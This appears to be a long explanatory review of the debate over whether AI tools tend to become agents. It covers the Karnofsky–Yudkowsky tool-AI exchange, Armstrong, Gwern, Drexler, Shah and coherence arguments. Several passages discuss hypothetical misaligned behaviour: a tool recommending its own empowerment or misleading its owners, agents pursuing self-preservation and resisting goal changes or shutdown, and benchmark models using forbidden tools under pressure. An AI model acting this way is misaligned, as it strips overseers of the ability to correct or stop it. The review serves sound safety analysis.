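# Whether AI systems tend to become agents, and whether the onset of agentic behaviour can be predicted

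## What agentic behaviour is, and whose incentive is in question

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an outcome, and adjusts them as results come in. Self-driving cars work this way, as does software that books a trip or fixes a bug in another program. Many AI systems are not agents. A translation program only turns one text into another. When a program predicts the shape of a protein, a chemist decides what to do with the prediction.

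Researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems can stay like the translation program. Some argue that any sufficiently capable system will end up pursuing goals, because users want it to, because training rewards it, or because the system itself would choose to. Others answer that systems can become very capable and remain tools or predictors. The two camps also disagree about whether anyone could predict the change, which affects oversight, meaning people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it. Much of the argument depends on the words "agent", "goal" and "incentive", which researchers have not always used in the same way.

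### Tools and agents

A route planner on a phone computes the quickest route to a destination and displays it, but its owner does the driving. A self-driving car given the same destination drives there itself and detours around any closed road it meets. A more autonomous system might also choose the destination, such as the dentist's office if its owner is overdue for a checkup.

The route planner is an example of "tool AI", a term from a dispute that began in 2011 for a system that computes and displays answers or plans and leaves the acting to people. The car is an agent. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent as a system that plans how to make progress, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats this loop. Self-driving cars and chess engines have loops of this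 kind, so agency is neither new nor limited to the language models behind today's chatbots.

By that definition, the system that picks the destination is no more an agent than the car. The two differ in where their goals come from. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most AI systems' goals. A passenger names the destination or an engineer assigns the coding task, and the system chooses only the steps in between. They do not think agency requires goals to be set from outside, since animals and people revise their goals as well as how they pursue them.

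Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton break it into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing among them, planning sequences, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little of several of these, while a grain of sand in the same current has none, even if it follows the same path. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compare a 2004 definition that requires only interaction, autonomy and adaptability with one from 2009 that also requires goals or norms to guide the behaviour. Under the 2004 definition, a system could become steadily more agentic without having any goal.

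Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system steers towards an outcome across varied situations and obstacles. To gauge it in the car, one would close roads, change the starting point and interrupt the satellite signal, and see how often the car still arrived. (Researchers have since tried to put numbers on the same property in language models.)

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to actions. The route planner has a simple one, a map with expected travel times, which it can use to calculate that crossing by the old bridge will add six minutes. Its map may well be better than the car's. A system can therefore know how the world responds to actions without taking any, which is the main reason some researchers think very knowledgeable AI could stay a tool. Language models seem to have at least the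 beginnings of such knowledge. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses 2023 experiments in which Gurnee and Tegmark examined language models using data on places, historical figures and news headlines. They found internal representations of space and time that held steady when the wording of the prompt changed, and individual artificial neurons that encoded coordinates.

### How developers turn a text predictor into an agent

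A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one in stages. In pretraining, they have the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Wherever the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. If someone types "I need to be in Lisbon by Friday" into a base model, the model continues the text, perhaps with the next line of a thriller.

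Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers first train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, after which the model responds to the same sentence about Lisbon with a list of flights. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

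The model's output is still text. To let the model buy a ticket, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, runs its actions and feeds back the results. The model writes a request for a flight search, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. (Reid and colleagues call the part that runs this loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the tools, memory and other additions.) The scaffold can also pause and ask a person to approve the purchase.

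The same set of weights can be part of a tool in one product and an agent in another, so whether "the model" is an agent depends partly on the surrounding software. Reid and colleagues call this software necessary but not sufficient. They credit much of the rapid improvement in agents since late 2024 to reinforcement learning at the companies that train the models, which made the models better at making multi-step plans and using tools. A developer can add or remove the surrounding software without changing the network, but behaviour that training has built into the weights is harder to remove.

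### What "onset" can mean

The onset of a behaviour is the point in training, or in a series of successive models, when it first appears reliably. A prediction about the onset of "agency" is hard to interpret unless we know which behaviour it refers to, because people use the word for at least three things.

Agentic behaviour can mean the capacity to carry out long tasks when asked, or a tendency to pursue aims that nobody set. Researchers distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do without being asked, and they need different tests for each. *PropensityBench* (2025) tries to isolate propensity by placing a model in a simulated workplace with tools that would finish its task by dangerous means, then sending messages that increase the pressure to finish. Because the model already has the tools, the test measures whether it chooses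 to use them. But the experimenters also set the task, so a model that uses a forbidden tool to complete it has not shown that it has a goal of its own.

The remaining sense concerns the inside of the network. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes the usual behavioural notion, on which a system is goal-directed if assuming it has a goal helps to predict what it does, from a mechanistic one, which concerns how the system represents and uses a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that looking at behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour is then treated as the mark of agency and a system that merely mimics it counts as an agent. This objection is strong against claims that a network contains a goal but weak against claims about skill, since we can tell whether a car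 has reached the station without knowing how it works inside.

Any of these can appear without the others. A car that can cross a continent when someone enters an address may sit unused for a year if nobody does. A less capable car might start trips on its own but soon get lost. An examiner who tested only its driving would record a failure and miss its tendency to start trips.

Skill does not require a represented goal either. Suppose engineers train a car on a single commute until it turns left at the bakery and right at the bridge out of habit. It reaches the office every morning, but its network may not represent the office at all. If the bridge closes, a car that stores its destination can search for another route, but this one cannot. Conversely, the route planner stores a destination but never moves. A language model writing dialogue for a burglar has to keep track of the burglar's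 goal, but this does not make the goal its own. Finding a goal represented inside a network is therefore weak evidence of agency unless someone also shows that the network uses that goal to choose actions.

### Agency as a way of predicting

Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about whether a system "really" has goals beyond how well assuming so predicts its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to reason from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does about a pot left on the burner. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position,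 and expect it to act accordingly. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they expect it not to take a knight because it would lose a rook a few moves later. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

That seems to count everything as an agent, even a lectern, since one can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that this supposition doesn't improve the prediction, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it then predicts well is an objective matter.

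*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any judgement about agency depends on the observer's prior commitments about where the system's boundary lies, what makes it the source of its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. In the case of the route planner, there is no agent if the boundary encloses only the phone, but if it also encloses a courier who obeys every instruction, the pair plans, acts, observes and plans again. *Can AI systems have free will?* argues against the idea that agency depends on the observer, and treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition. It compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

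The AI researcher Richard Ngo has raised a more practical objection. The intentional stance works on people and animals because we already have a fair idea of what they want. We have no such prior knowledge about a network with a trillion weights, and a theory of agency ought to settle how far ordinary ideas about wanting extend to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the intentional stance but concedes that attributing beliefs and intentions to a language model can be much harder than attributing them to a human or an animal. A model may give inconsistent answers when the wording of a question changes, and then no single set of beliefs fits it well.

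*True Believers* contains the start of a reply. The inner states of a simple thermostat could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that they are about heat. If the device is given eyes, some knowledge of geography and the means to buy its own fuel, its internal organisation suits fewer and fewer other jobs, until in effect it mirrors its surroundings. Versatile behaviour is therefore some evidence about a system's internal organisation. But it is better evidence that the system represents the world than of what the system will aim at in circumstances nobody has yet observed, which forecasts of AI behaviour are about. Ngo's objection therefore seems right that, for forecasting, the intentional stance has to be supplemented with facts about how the network learned or how it works.

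### Whose incentive

An incentive makes an action worth taking for someone who wants something. The meaning of "all AI systems have an incentive to become agents" depends on who that someone is, which is left unstated.

If the incentive belongs to the system, the claim assumes much of what it is supposed to establish, because only a system that already has goals can gain, by its own standards, from pursuing them more effectively. A car with the goal of arriving would have reason to prefer a full battery and permission to use the bus lane, if it could reason. A route planner has no such goal, so nothing is better or worse for it whether its owner drives, walks or stays at home. The claim therefore covers only AI systems with goals, and it explains how a weak agent might become a stronger one, but not how a tool becomes an agent. To support it, a researcher would have to show that the system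 already had a goal and that it took steps nobody had requested to expand what it could do.

The incentive may instead belong to the people who build and buy AI. This version is the easiest to believe, and it doesn't require AI to have a psychology. Chai and Railton point out that driverless taxis would be useless to the public if the rider had to specify every manoeuvre. They also cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents, though a developer who is exploring agents may never build one. *Can AI systems have free will?* suggests that the demand for explainable AI may also favour designs with stable goals, because people find "it did this in order to get that" easier to follow than an account of the algorithm. These incentives don't apply to all systems. Someone who wants a contract translated doesn't need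 the system to negotiate it as well, and even where an agent would be useful, legal liability or distrust can outweigh the convenience. The relevant evidence is what customers pay for and whether an agent does a given job better or more cheaply than a person using a tool.

Finally, the training process has incentives only in the sense that it selects behaviour, strengthening whatever scores well whether or not anyone intended it. If checking one's work and trying another approach after a failure raise the score, training will tend to produce networks that do both. Chai and Railton give a general reason to expect agency to help here, which is that acting and seeing what follows is a good way to learn. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. But its success does not show that a network whose task is to predict text would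 begin to act, because board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero was trained from the start to choose moves.

Selection can also favour steering that no one intended. Suppose engineers score the route planner on how accurately it predicts arrival times and keep adjusting it using real journeys. It might improve its score by sending drivers along slow, predictable roads, which would influence the traffic it was built to forecast. Whether real training has effects like this depends on what the developers score, whether the system's outputs affect that score by changing the world, and whether some less agentic solution scores just as well. Answering those questions requires experiments that vary the training and examine the resulting networks, rather than surveys of buyers.

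Each of the three kinds of incentive can lead to the next. If customers prefer systems that act to systems that only give advice, developers have a reason to train for long tasks. That training may favour networks that represent goals and act on them, and such a system might then benefit from more freedom of action. The sequence could also stop after the first step, with many agents on the market that carry out their assigned tasks and have no further goals.

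## 2011 to 2019: whether AI tools would give way to AI agents

### Separating the plan from the act

The dispute over tool AI began when Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity. The institute expected that someone would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It also expected the machine to reshape the world to suit whatever goal the machine had. The institute therefore worked on how to give such a machine a goal acceptable to people, but Karnofsky wondered why the machine had to have a goal at all.

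He put this to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a telephone call in May 2011 and then in emails. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, recorded the exchange. If a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, Karnofsky asked, why couldn't its designers have it report the results and do nothing else? He sketched a program of this kind, the "Google Maps AGI". It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, and keeps the action whose outcome scores highest. In symbols, it finds

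a* = the action a in A for which U(f(a, D)) is largest,

where A is the list of actions, D the data, f the prediction procedure and U the scoring rule. The last line of the program displays a*.

The public version, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, came out on 11 May 2012. It described a tool and an agent as two-step programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate results and the best alternatives. The agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, and so choose which kind of system to have. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could just as easily display its candidate answers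 with a score beside each. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since neither of its steps instructs it to bring anything about. He also thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, and this prediction was concrete enough for *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) to try to score it.

Tallinn's main worry was that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by adding a few lines of code. He imagined a "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for data that would remove oxygen from the atmosphere if sent over the internet, then sends that data. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion would probably be easy, but he doubted that sensible owners would want it. Connecting Google Maps to a car, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", although Google had already announced its self-driving cars. He was more afraid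 of a greedy owner who would follow the tool's advice on how to take over the world.

The essay also answers some objections that Karnofsky had heard in conversation. Many people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program was bound to be an agent. He replied that developers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others thought a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and, where more would help, display what it recommended collecting and why. People could drop particular checks once experience had shown that they were unnecessary. He accepted that someone might build an agent to win a race for power, but argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory and would have to be stopped by security measures.

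Karnofsky assumed that people would write the program by hand. He told Tallinn that learning general intelligence by trial and error seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world, and that most useful superhuman programs had come from people who worked out the right method and coded it. A programmer can delete the line of a hand-written program that executes the plan. The neural networks that developers built after 2020 have no such line, because they came from training. Karnofsky's distinction therefore applies only to the scaffold around them.

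### What the user gets to see

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered within six weeks in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He left open whether a planner of this kind might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe.

Part of Yudkowsky's case was that the plan a planner finds would depend on the shortcuts it uses to search as well as on what the user asked for. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a planner for arbitrary problems could check only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where mathematicians and computer scientists took 30 years to show that some positions need at least 20 moves and to devise a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing new methods and running new code, so a planner would have to be capable of original research to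 outdo them.

Displaying the results is also difficult. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, so something has to select what the user sees. If the designers tell the program to choose the explanation that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs, they have given it an objective about the user's state of mind. A commenter, Viliam_Bur, had described how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. In despair he ends his life, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease at no cost.

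The example depends on what the program scores. Karnofsky's program scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, then displays the highest-scoring plan by a fixed procedure. Viliam_Bur's program scores its own message by what will happen once the patient reads it. This second program is already steering events, even though it can only display messages, so calling it a tool misdescribes its design. Karnofsky made much the same point in the comments, where he proposed a program that would print its plan and answer questions about it using fixed algorithms that had no goal.

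Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed algorithm could do this. In his example, two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information about how much she values the music might not report the loss, and a program that lists every physical consequence would never finish. Karnofsky replied that software developers had repeatedly overcome such difficulties, and that people understand a route map, for example, without understanding the calculation behind it. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films customers would like. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of finding out, but neither had checked.

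All of this bears more on whether tools are safe than on whether they turn into agents. Yudkowsky's best evidence on the second question was a list of ordinary programs that act without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture this way, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that waits for their input and overlook the rest. Programmers ask for human input where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, he argued, and more often than not they don't. This weakens Karnofsky's inference from existing software to a tool-like AGI, but it doesn't show that a program which already gives advice will start to act.

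Some of the institute's critics took its position to be that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one of them challenged it to prove this as a theorem. A commenter on the other side disowned that claim and made a narrower one, that a badly specified tool goes wrong in much the same way as a badly specified agent. Karnofsky had guessed that AI experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had changed his view after getting to know the field better, and had become more worried about AI.

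### Plans that include the planner

In July 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described in *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) how a tool might cause its own conversion into an agent. He imagined someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and because it is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself, the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The more intelligent the tool, the better this plan would become. The conversion might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or it could arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

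Suppose a hospital asks such a tool how to shorten its waiting list. The tool predicts that hiring two more schedulers would cut the average wait by five days, and that letting the tool itself book and rebook appointments around the clock would cut it by twelve. It lists the second plan first because that plan does better on the measure the hospital chose, not because the tool desires power.

The formula for Karnofsky's program shows when this can happen. The scoring rule U has to rate outcomes in the world, such as the length of a waiting list. The list of actions A has to include changes to the tool or its powers, and the prediction procedure f has to cover what the tool would do with them. A route planner meets none of these conditions. Its list contains only routes along the road network, so it can never recommend that it drive the car itself, and a more capable route planner will only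 find better routes. A program that predicts protein shapes doesn't rank plans at all. Armstrong's "almost any goal" is therefore right, if at all, only for general-purpose planners that can consider changes to themselves or their powers. Even for these planners, handing over control adds little to the score if people can carry out the plan nearly as well, and it may lower the score if the scoring rule includes the risk.

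Armstrong adds that, depending on its preferences, the tool might mislead its owners about what the plan would do. Ranking plans is not enough to produce this behaviour. The hospital's tool scores the plan at twelve days whether or not the managers adopt it, so misleading them would not improve the score. It could do so only in a system that scores its messages by their effects.

Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that a tool does nothing by default. If told to do a finite task and stop, it would not be expected to create an agent that carries on, because that would be disobedient. The reply was that stopping one's own calculation is different from making sure that nothing further happens. A tool told to suggest a plan and stop can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stop. This seems correct, but whoever reads the plan still decides whether to carry it out.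 Another reader expected advanced tools to descend from earlier tools that had not turned themselves into agents, and wanted research on whether to expect a sudden change along the way. A defender of the argument said that it held in a toy example, but conceded that working out how far it applied to real systems was "a much longer project".

### Time spent waiting for a person

People may give a tool more freedom even if the tool does nothing to bring this about. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said he did this routinely. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible, though he still got surprises.

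Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave a fuller account of the pressure behind such decisions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that he revised over several years. Its economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one can speed up a process by improving part of it. If human review takes a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

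1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose each case takes an hour, half for the machine's work and half for a person's review. A machine ten times faster cuts the total to 33 minutes, and one a hundred times faster cuts it to a little over 30. However fast the machine gets, the firm will never handle cases more than twice as quickly as it did at first. As the machine improves, the firm would also gain more speed by dropping the review. At the start, dropping it would double the firm's speed. Once the machine is a hundred times faster, dropping it would multiply the firm's speed at that point by about a hundred.

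Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose every trade to its competitors. Amdahl's law is less decisive elsewhere, because it concerns steps that have to follow one another. A bank can hire more reviewers and approve more loans per day, even though each applicant still waits half an hour. It can also check only a sample of loans, or only the largest. Review still adds delay and expense, but a firm may accept both if a single bad decision would cost it enough.

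Keeping a person involved may also make the results worse. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare the openings. Gwern expects the same elsewhere, because people who rarely overrule a machine lose the skill to do so. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and in most work it is much harder to tell when the person has stopped being useful.

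He also argues that people want an outcome rather than the tool's output. Users of Google Maps want to arrive without having to drive, and investors want money rather than excellent advice about shares. He allows that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks buyers and developers will always have these incentives to adopt them.

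### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern put more weight on the other half of his essay, which claims that agents will be better at thinking as well as acting. He argued that a system that can choose what to compute, study and try will learn more than one that makes its best guess from a fixed dataset.

Gwern cites a known result for a toy problem in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Choosing the examples, rather than sampling them at random, reduces the number needed for an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). For example, a chemist looking for the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a glue fails would need on the order of 1,000 tests at random temperatures to locate it to within a degree. Always testing the middle of the remaining range would take only ten, since each test halves the range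 and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

He finds similar gains at every level of a neural network's work. While processing an input, a network can focus on the most relevant parts (called attention) or compute for longer on hard questions. During training, an algorithm can pick the next examples and decide how large a correction to make after each. One learning system can design another, choosing the number of layers and other settings that engineers used to pick by hand.

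The gains are largest where success is rare. A robot arm might have to grip a cup by making 20 small movements in the right order, with ten options for each. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a data set of random ones will almost certainly contain no successful grip for a tool to learn from. An arm that can try movements and build on those that bring it closer will succeed much sooner. Gwern's real example is AlphaGo, the program for the board game Go. By his account, learning to predict human players' moves first took it to professional level. Playing against itself then took it beyond any human, because it could explore positions that appeared in no human game.

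Most of these examples don't involve agency, if that means pursuing an outcome in the world. Translation programs use attention and still only translate. An automated search can design an image classifier that only classifies. In such cases, Gwern shows that loops of trying and adjusting are useful while people build a system, and the finished product may contain none. Experiments in the outside world are different, because a system that runs them is acting. Karnofsky's answer still applies, since the tool can recommend an experiment and leave people to run it. But each result then has to wait for a person, and Amdahl's law applies to learning as it did to trading. How much this matters depends on how many experiments the problem takes. A drug company that runs two trials a year would lose little time, while a robot that needs a million attempts to learn to grip could not learn this way.

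Gwern admits that the extra flexibility is harder to build, may take more data and can take much more computation to train, but he expects it to win in the long run as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

### The best agent and the best tool

The essay also gives a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent that takes no action except communicating behaves exactly like a tool, so the possible tools are a subset of the possible agents. The best agent therefore does at least as well as the best tool, and it does better wherever an action other than communicating helps.

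Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn where acting is useless and to stop acting there, or it will keep making moves that a tool would have avoided. Where acting does help, the agent must keep working long enough to make up for its losses from experimenting. If it loses 200 points to mistakes while it explores and then scores one point more per task than the tool, it breaks even after 200 tasks, so the tool would still be ahead after 50.

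The proof is sound under those conditions, but it establishes less than the essay's title suggests. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers have to choose between the ones they can build. A good map, for example, is a better purchase than a self-driving car that often crashes. If the score includes the harm from accidents and the value of being able to correct the system, the best agent for some jobs may be one that never acts, and is therefore a tool. Gwern notes that a reader could accept the proof and still think that the best tools are just as intelligent as the best agents. Even when a better agent exists, a tool such as a phone's route planner gives way only if a person replaces it or a training process rewards it for acting.

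### Bounded services and one-day plans

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave a different forecast in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Gwern summarises it as the view that narrow tools will win commercially despite the benefits of agency. Drexler called his model comprehensive AI services. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) describes it as many separate systems that solve hard problems together, each working on a limited task that comes to an end. One service might spend an hour producing a plan for a distant goal. Another would take the plan, spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for the service after it. No single service would optimise over the long term, although each might pursue a goal within its hour.

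This partly answers Gwern's argument, because the whole collection of services can act, and so can be fast and even experiment. But a planner and an executor that pass results between them form the loop of planning, acting and observing that defines an agent, even if no component would count as one alone. The case for services is that people can inspect the plan between one hour and the next, and that no component has a reason to protect itself beyond the end of its task. Shah points out that the second advantage depends on how the services work inside. If developers built each service to maximise its reward over all time, the hourly limit would offer little protection.

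Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the important distinction was between systems that pursue long-term goals and systems that don't, rather than between agents and tools. A system that imitates a person may act all day without a goal of its own. In an earlier post in the same series, he had reviewed the reasons people might build goal-directed systems anyway. The simplest was that people have goals and want help with them. Shah replied that this requires the person and the system to pursue the goal together, but doesn't require the system to pursue it alone. A person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. He did not claim this was safe, since a very powerful planner could probably do serious harm in a day.

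Another reason was that pursuing a goal can turn up solutions nobody had thought of, such as AlphaGo's famous move 37. Shah thought this was a good argument, and wanted researchers to look for other ways to get the same benefit, such as having a machine reason as a person does but for much longer. He gave less weight to the fact that people, the most intelligent agents we know of, have goals, because people are a single case, or one of a few if animals such as octopuses count, and evolution produced all of them.

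Shah thought reinforcement learning was the method most likely to surpass human performance. In theory it trains a system to maximise its reward indefinitely, but he observed that the systems of the time mostly repeated what had worked before and trained in episodes that ended. To train an AI chief executive this way, developers would have to let it run a company from start to finish many times. He concluded that such jobs would probably need another method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. This was a reasonable inference from the methods of 2019, but it depended on systems continuing to generalise poorly from short tasks to long ones.

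Shah still thought it quite likely that superintelligent systems would be goal-directed by default, for economic reasons, but he denied that they had to be. He also rejected the argument that a rationally consistent system must have goals. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, was about equally pessimistic about both approaches. He wrote that goal-directed agents are efficient without further effort, whereas the designers of an alternative have to make it both efficient and safe, and competition may push them back towards something very like a goal-directed agent. Shah answered that a real chance of catastrophe is itself an economic cost, and that if researchers could convince developers of the danger, the alternatives would not have to perform quite as well. That would work only if developers expected to bear the cost themselves. A company that gains the whole profit from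 an agent but shares the risk with everyone else has a reason to build it even when the total risk outweighs the profit.

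## 2018 to 2024: whether rational consistency makes a system pursue goals

Shah's view that superintelligent systems need not pursue goals conflicted with an older argument, based on logic rather than markets. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. According to this argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice and correct the inconsistency, and an agent with fully consistent preferences behaves as though it were pursuing one goal as effectively as it can. A capable system would therefore become goal-directed even if nobody wanted it to.

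### Paying to go round in a circle

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who repeated it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro held that if a system's preferences don't fit a utility function, a consistent set of numerical scores for outcomes, the system has "vulnerabilities" that lead it to waste resources.

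*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If it starts with an apple and will pay a cent each time to swap its fruit for one it prefers, it will exchange the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again and three cents less. A trader who repeated this cycle a thousand times would make $30. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has lost out by its own standards, because it wants fruit and could have spent the money on some.

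An agent that maximises expected utility can't fall into this trap. It gives each outcome o a utility u(o), and for each available action a it works out

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of p(o given a) × u(o),

where p is the probability of the outcome if it takes that action. It then picks the action with the highest total. If an apple scores 3, a pear 2 and nothing 0, the agent will take a pear over an even chance of an apple, which is worth only 1.5.

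John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent regards at least one as no worse than the other. It therefore either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
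- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The fruit preferences break this axiom.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would get Z otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

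Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose reply to Karnofsky had helped start the dispute over tool AI, gave a version of the argument that applies to machines nobody can inspect. If people could foresee that a superintelligent system would pay a cent to have a switch thrown and another cent to have it thrown back, he argued, the system could foresee it too and would stop. To an outside observer, it would therefore appear to maximise expected utility.

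Some things, which researchers call instrumental subgoals, would help such a maximiser achieve almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to win at chess both do better with more computers, and both fail if someone switches them off first. Omohundro and later writers expected capable systems to pursue these subgoals and to resist attempts to change their goals.

### A utility function for twitching

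Shah published his rebuttal in December 2018. Take any system at all, he argued, and list what it would do in every situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened up to that moment. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system does a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

For any system, one can write a utility function that gives a point at each step for the action the system actually takes and nothing for any other action. Over a hundred steps, a robot that only twitches scores 100 out of 100 on its function, and so does a robot that always picks the option labelled "A". Because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that a superintelligent system will maximise one does not narrow down what it will do.

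A money pump would not show that the robot is inconsistent either. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this part of Shah's case with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but wanted the trip. The agent with the fruit might likewise enjoy trading an apple for a quince and the quince for a pear. Its trades are a waste only if we assume that it cares about what it ends up holding, and the axioms don't specify what preferences are about.

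Shah also pointed out that in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything exactly, the axioms require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. If advanced AI is dangerous, it ought to be dangerous in that world too, and it would be odd if the danger came from the system preferring X to Z whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z.

He agreed that nobody would build a superintelligence that twitched, but an argument that relies on this depends on what people would choose to build, and not on logic alone. He also expected a system with an explicit utility function to usually be goal-directed, because its designers would have to keep the function simple. None of this contradicted Omohundro, who defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, and then asked how such a system would develop.

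Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's construction but proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. Fernandez compared two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other treats the robot as a maximiser, so it has to model the whole world and calculate which movement would produce exactly the consequences that the robot produces. It is much longer and predicts no better. Dennett had made a similar point about the lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is.

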